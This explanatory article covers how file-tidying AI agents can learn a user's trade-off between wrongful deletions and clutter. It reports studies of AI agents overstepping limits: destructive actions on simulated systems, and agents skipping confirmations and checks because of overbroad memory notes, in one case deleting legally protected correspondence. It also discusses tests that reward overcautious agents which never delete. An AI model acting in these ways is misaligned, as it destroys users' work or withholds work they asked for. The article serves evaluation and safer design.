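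Anthropic ran two similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One put the model in a simulated environment, where a developer can present the same opportunity for harm many times. The other had it continue from recorded Claude Code sessions, which are closer to ordinary work, with half-finished changes and instructions that may be unclear.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the results, gives these failure rates for a test of destructive actions on simulated production systems:

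| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 in the replayed coding sessions, so both kinds of test show improvement. Opus 4.5's 25% failure rate came from a test built to provoke mistakes, so it doesn't mean that the model destroyed something in a quarter of its everyday tasks.

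Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In June 2026, it described Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in overall behaviour but said the model still sometimes acted destructively.

### What the scores reward

A test that counts only destructive actions gives a perfect score to an agent that never deletes anything. The test has no penalty for leftover clutter, which makes R infinite. By the threshold formula, an agent scored this way should delete a file only when certain that nobody wants it.

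Suppose a test folder holds 20 wanted files and 80 unwanted ones. One agent deletes nothing. Another deletes 60 files, including one the user wanted, and leaves 21 unwanted files. If each leftover file counts as 1 and a regretted deletion counts as R, the first agent scores 80 and the second scores R + 21, where lower is better. The second agent is better for any user whose R is below 59, but a test that counted only regretted deletions would always rank it last.

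OpenAI's results for destructive actions in office applications count only harmful outcomes. Every task had a safe way to finish, but giving up or asking needless questions would not hurt an agent's score. OpenAI and Anthropic both track excessive caution in other ways. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was less destructive and also refused fewer requests unnecessarily, and OpenAI tests whether its models refuse harmless requests. Neither measure counts files that an agent should have cleared away.

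The routine tasks used to evaluate YoloFS come closer to measuring both mistakes. The researchers compared each finished folder with the expected result, so an agent that left a file it was told to delete would fail the task. They also counted how often the agent interrupted the user. But the instructions specified what to do, so the tasks didn't test whether an agent could work out which files the user still wanted.

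Requiring a model to finish its task as well as preserve the user's work can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's test with planted user changes, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got the same combined score but failed in different ways. If the scores are shares of tasks, the results divide like this:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote the user's changes | 12% | 17% |
| Preserved the changes but didn't complete the task correctly | 44% | 39% |
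| Preserved the changes and completed the task | 44% | 44% |

The combined score treats an overwrite and an unfinished task as equally bad, so its R is 1 if unfinished tasks are a proxy for clutter. At an R of 19, the average penalty per task would be 2.7 for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.5 would be clearly better. Publishing separate figures for each kind of failure would let people make this comparison with their own R. Counting leftover files and unnecessary questions too would make the comparison much more useful for choosing an agent to tidy a folder.

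## How can an agent learn how one user weighs the two mistakes?

An agent needs to estimate R, how many times worse a particular user considers a regretted deletion than a leftover file, and a wrong estimate can greatly increase the user's losses. Suppose the agent finds 1,000 old files, each with a 3% chance of being wanted. If each unwanted file left behind counts as a loss of 1, keeping them all has an expected loss of 970. Deleting them all has an expected loss of 300 for a user with an R of 10, but 3,000 for a user with an R of 100, so deleting is better for the first user and keeping is better for the second.

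Nobody seems to have measured how much R varies between people, but people differ widely in related ways. About half of US adults in representative surveys were loss tolerant. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) examines how people choose between chatbot answers. In its data, 16% of users gave no weight to an answer's judged accuracy, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times as much weight as the average user. Many users' tastes in features such as emoji and tables were the opposite of the average. If R varies as much, a default that suits the average user will be wrong for many others.

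### Does personality predict regret?

Some people think mostly about what they might gain and others about mistakes they might avoid, a difference psychologists call regulatory focus. In *At Least I Tried*, Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar (2016) gave 330 Israeli adults six stories like the one about Paul and George, in which one person makes a change, the other doesn't, and both do badly. In four of the stories, participants rated each person's regret from 0 to 100.

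Participants who focused on gains expected less regret after a change than those who focused on avoiding mistakes. Their focus did not consistently affect regret over leaving things alone. If this carries over to files, a gain-focused user may mind a wrongful deletion less but mind clutter about as much, which would lower R.

But the effect was small. On one of the two scales, a participant's score was their average agreement with gain-focused statements minus their average agreement with mistake-focused ones, both out of nine. Each one-point increase in this score was associated with about 1.8 points less regret over a change. Having a reason for the change, such as an earlier failure, lowered regret by about 8 points, about as much as a four-point difference in score. An agent would probably learn more from what the user asked for than from the user's personality.

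The direction of the link is also uncertain, since Itzkin and colleagues cite an earlier study of online shopping in which gain-focused people regretted their actions more. Their own result is only a correlation, because the word-completion task they used to try to shift participants' focus had no measurable effect.

### What a hoarding score measures

A questionnaire about files might be more useful than one about personality. Neave and three colleagues developed the Digital Hoarding Questionnaire in *Digital hoarding behaviours* (2019). Respondents rate ten statements, six about difficulty deleting files ("Deleting certain files would be like losing part of myself") and four about accumulating them ("I lose track of how many digital files I possess").

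In a sample of 203 workers, people who scored higher on difficulty deleting or on accumulating said they stored more work files. The correlations were 0.35 for difficulty deleting and 0.46 for accumulating. Both scores were fairly stable. When 50 people answered again six weeks later, the correlations with their earlier scores were 0.74 for difficulty deleting and 0.66 for accumulating.

The scores correlated less strongly with how often people said they deleted things. Accumulators reported deleting emails less often, with correlations of up to 0.36. The paper also concludes that people with difficulty deleting are reluctant to delete documents, presentations and photographs. But the printed correlations for those files are negative, which by the paper's scoring would mean these people delete them more often.

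All these figures are self-reported. No published study seems to have compared the scores with a log of real deletions, so nobody knows how well the questionnaire predicts them. Another paper, *Hoarding knowledge or hoarding stress?*, criticises the questionnaire for focusing on work email and overemphasising emotion.

An experiment with imaginary objects offers some indirect support for questionnaires of this kind. In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Hoarding from an Experimental Perspective*, Preston, Muroff and Wengrovitz (2009) asked 89 students which of 107 pictured objects they would take home for free. The students then had to discard some, until the rest would fit in a paper bag. They took from 0 to 82 objects. The 14 students in the group that took and kept the most also reported more trouble discarding things in everyday life. They averaged 12.1 on that part of a hoarding questionnaire,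 compared with 7.8 in each of the other two groups.

Even an accurate hoarding score might not reveal R. In *Digital hoarding and personal use digital data*, Sillence, Dawson and colleagues (2023) gave the Digital Hoarding Questionnaire to 167 people and asked about the personal data on their main device. People with higher scores were more attached to their items and more distressed at the thought of losing them, but also had more difficulty finding things. Greater distress over a loss raises R and greater trouble from clutter lowers it, so R stays the same if both double.

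### Four ways to learn R

An agent could give the user a general questionnaire, ask about one concrete trade-off, watch what the user deletes and restores, or record the user's answers to its requests. The effort and errors listed below for each method are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost to the user | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | A few minutes, once | Large, because it measures a general tendency and not R |
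| Trade-off question | A few seconds for each kind of item | Moderate, because people can mispredict their regret |
| Watching deletions and restores | No effort, but some loss of privacy | Large at first, because effort and unnoticed losses can look like preferences |
| Recording answers to requests | Very little, if the agent is asking anyway | Small for careful answers about similar files, large for habitual approval |

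The most direct way for an agent to learn about R is to ask a trade-off question, such as "Would you rather I left 50 stray files or lost one old draft you need?" A user who prefers the stray files has an R above 50 for old drafts. If the agent asks about a risk of losing the draft instead, it has to state the chance, because otherwise it can't tell what chance the user had in mind. Someone who prefers 50 stray files to a 10% chance of losing the draft has an R above 500.

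A few more questions can narrow the range. If R could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, the agent could start by asking about 100 stray files, then ask about 10 or 1,000 depending on the answer. After four accurate answers, the top of the remaining range would be less than twice the bottom.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) supports asking the user for one comparison at a time. Its method, UserAlign, shows a user two responses from a language model and keeps the preferred one to compare with another. It reached high win rates with few questions when choosing from pools of 20 texts or 40 images. But people can see which of two pictures they like, while they have to imagine a loss to answer a question about R, so their answers about files may be less accurate.

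Watching the user takes less of their time but gives weaker evidence. A restored file shows that the user wanted it, which helps the agent estimate p for similar files. It doesn't show whether losing the file would have been a nuisance or a disaster. The agent can learn more if the user explains why they restored it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting users correct the agent's work and also give it instructions such as "Always ask before X".

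The agent can also combine the user's stated rules with a record of their past choices. *DRACULA* (2026), a paper on research agents, includes a separate prompt for each. One gives the model preferences that the user wrote after considerable experience with the system. The other lists actions the system proposed earlier and whether the user selected them. For files, the user could state a rule that they keep old drafts, and the record might reveal exceptions they forgot to mention.

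*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes training small models on a user's past approvals and refusals of an agent's requests. Such a model could apply what it learned to similar actions and give older answers less weight, whereas an "always allow" button permanently approves one action.

When an agent has only a few answers from a user, it could also draw on the choices of similar users. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) uses this approach to predict what data people will let an agent share. For deletion, the approach would be risky if the new user had unusual preferences, so the agent should give other users' choices less weight as it collects more of the user's own answers.

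An agent could sensibly ask one trade-off question about the main kind of file in the job, then update its estimate from the user's answers to requests it had to make anyway. This avoids a long questionnaire, and the first answer is better evidence of how the user weighs the two mistakes than a full folder is.

### What one refusal reveals

Suppose a user's R is either 10 or 100, and the agent considers both equally likely. It offers to delete a file that it estimates has a 3% chance of being useful, and the user is equally unsure. By the threshold formula, a user with an R of 10 should accept if the chance is below about 9%, while a user with an R of 100 should accept only if it is below about 1%. Now suppose that 10% of answers are mistakes, and the user declines:

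P(R = 100, given a refusal) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If the user also declines to delete a similar file, the chance rises to almost 99%, provided that mistakes in the two answers are independent.

The agent can then calculate a new limit from the average R. Before the question, the average was 55 and the limit was 1.8%. A refusal raises the average to 91 and lowers the limit to 1.1%, while an acceptance would lower the average to 19 and raise the limit to 5%. The agent would already keep other files that have a 3% chance of being useful, so a refusal doesn't change what it does with them, but an acceptance would lead it to delete them.

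How much the agent learns also depends on which files it asks about. A user with an R of 10 and a user with an R of 100 would both let it delete an installer with a 0.1% chance of being useful, and both would refuse if the chance were 20%. They would disagree only about files with a chance between about 1% and 9%, so fifty approvals to delete obvious junk don't help the agent tell which kind of user it has.

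A user may also refuse because they know they need the file, whatever their R is. If there is an even chance that the user remembers the file well enough to know whether they want it, the refusal raises the chance that R is 100 to only about 82%. The agent could find out more by asking, "Do you need this file, or are you just not sure?"

Habitual approval also makes R harder to learn. Suppose a user approves 70% of requests unread and reads the rest. After a refusal, the chance that R is 100 still rises to 90%, because the user must have read that request. After an approval, the chance that R is 10 rises only to 57%.

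### How a small permission spreads

People may also tell an agent to stop asking. *PrefIx* (2026) describes users who want an agent to confirm every action, confirm once for a group of related actions, or never confirm. That preference isn't the same as R, because a user may turn off confirmation either because they don't mind losing files or because they hate interruptions and expect the agent to leave doubtful files alone.

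In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models and GPT-5.6 to test what happens when an agent remembers a user's request to stop asking for confirmation. Each agent did one of 20 minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or emptying a scratch folder. When it asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to bother. The agent then wrote itself a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

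In a new session, with its note already loaded, the agent received one of 200 much weightier tasks, half from everyday life and half from programming. In each, looking into the task revealed a reason to check with the user before continuing. A language model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the earlier chores and 9 for these tasks.

The table shows how often the Claude models acted without checking, averaged over the everyday and programming tasks. In the transcript condition, the agent had the full record of the earlier chore instead of its note.

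| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Notes also made GPT-5.6 more likely to act without checking. All this happened even though the agents were instructed to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

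In another 100 scenarios, the agent had no user to ask but could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in at least 66% of runs and Opus 4.7 in at least 35%, compared with less than 1% for both without notes. In one scenario, Opus 4.7 had a note from deleting a scheduled job. In all ten runs with that note, it applied new storage rules without testing them and deleted eleven years of simulated correspondence that a legal order protected. It did this in none of the ten runs without the note. A user's wish to avoid interruptions doesn't justify skipping a check that interrupts no one.

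Part of the problem was how the agents wrote their notes. A model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. But even notes that seemed fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones.

Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke this failure and gave each agent only a short scripted history, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Fable 5's much lower rate shows that the problem varies greatly between models.

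Agents may also apply a lesson about caution too broadly. In another part of the study, some users asked for tougher feedback after errors had slipped through. Notes from those sessions led four of the five Claude models to report flaws in 46% to 65% of sound arguments, up from 4% or less. An agent that records how upset a user was about one lost file might start leaving clutter everywhere, though this study didn't test that.

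### A separate R for each kind of item

An agent should therefore store R by kind of item and by how much is at stake, along with the evidence for it. A record for one user might look like this:

| Kind of item | What the user did | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own scratch files | Said "no need to ask" | It can delete these without asking |
| Installers with a 0.1% chance of being useful | Approved 50 deletions | R for installers is probably below 999 |
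| Old drafts with a 3% chance of being useful | Declined twice | R for drafts is probably above 32 |
| Signed contracts | Nothing yet | It should use the cautious default |

An agent can reasonably use evidence about old drafts to adjust its estimate for old exports if both would take about as long to replace. But permission to delete something trivial shouldn't make the agent more willing to delete contracts.

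Asking what to do next time can help an agent avoid applying a preference too broadly. A survey in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that adds short study sessions to a calendar. Respondents say whether they would want the agent to propose the next session first or add it and then tell them. A tidying agent could ask, "Next time I find old installers, should I delete them and tell you, or ask first?" Permission to delete installers would not extend to drafts.

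Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope and asking the user before relying on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. Because even narrow notes led to unsafe actions, the software that runs the agent's commands should enforce these limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* proposes asking questions at the start of a task, such as "Should the agent be allowed to access files outside the project directory?" The software can then enforce the answers regardless of how the model interprets a note.

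### Silence and unnoticed losses

For medium-risk actions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends notifying the user and allowing a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. That may be acceptable for moving a file to the trash, but when the agent estimates R, it shouldn't assume that a user who didn't cancel approved of the action.

Suppose the user sees only 20% of these notifications in time, and again has an R of either 10 or 100. Each notification is about a file with a 3% chance of being useful, and 10% of the user's decisions are mistakes. If the user doesn't respond to one notification, the chance that R is 10 rises from 50% to only 54%. After five without a response, it is about 71%. An agent that counted those five silences as considered approvals would be more than 99.99% sure that R is 10.

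A lack of restores can be just as misleading. Suppose the agent moves 100 files to the trash. The user wants three of them but notices and restores only one before the trash empties. The agent would estimate p at 1%, when it is really 3%. If the user's R is 50 even with the trash folder, the limit is about 2%, so the agent would keep deleting similar files when it should stop.

To correct for this, the agent could show the user a random sample of files before the trash empties and ask which ones they would have missed. If p is 3%, a sample of 20 would contain no wanted files more than half the time, so the agent would need to combine several samples. Seeing the files might also make people want them again, as happened with some of the cloud storage users, which would make the estimate of p too high.

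### When people share a folder

Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy a folder she shares with Ben. Her R is 10 and his is 100. Each has a 3% chance of wanting a particular draft, and a stray file bothers them equally. If the agent counts only Ana's losses, the expected loss is 0.3 from deleting the draft and 0.97 from keeping it, so the agent should delete it. If the agent counts both people's losses, the expected loss is 3.3 from deleting the draft and 1.94 from keeping it, so the agent should keep it.

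To add up Ana's and Ben's losses, the agent needs more than their two ratios. R compares how bad the two mistakes are for one person, so it can't show whether clutter bothers Ana more than it bothers Ben. They could also exaggerate their losses if they knew the agent was adding them up. Often, the agent would do better to hide the draft from Ana's view and leave it in Ben's. If the folder can't show them different things, the agent should get Ben's agreement before deleting the draft, or ask whoever is responsible for the folder.

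Ana's habits with her own files may not predict how she would treat Ben's. In the experiment with pictured objects, students also went through items that another participant had supposedly chosen. The group that kept the most for themselves didn't discard significantly fewer of these items than the other groups, but that group was small, so the experiment could have missed a difference. Students were also told to discard whatever they themselves didn't want, a rule that an agent shouldn't apply to a shared folder.

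### What the agent needs to record

A detailed history of someone's deletions might reveal that they restored a letter from a divorce lawyer or erased photographs of a former partner. A hoarding score is sensitive too, because it may hint at a person's mental health. *From the Cluttered Room to the Full Hard Drive* (Bravo-Adasme, Cataldo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 344 university students, found that symptoms of hoarding disorder predicted digital hoarding. Its model, which also included factors such as stress and memory, explained 37.6% of the differences in digital hoarding between students.

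The agent can update R from a record such as "declined two of three draft deletions", without the names or contents of the files, and that record can stay on the user's computer. Learning from similar users, however, requires pooling people's choices, and a developer should ask each person's permission before including theirs.

Users should also be able to see, correct and erase what the agent has inferred. Few people will know what an R of 100 means, so the agent could say, "I'll leave up to 100 old drafts in place to avoid losing one you need." A user who finds that too cautious can then tell the agent.
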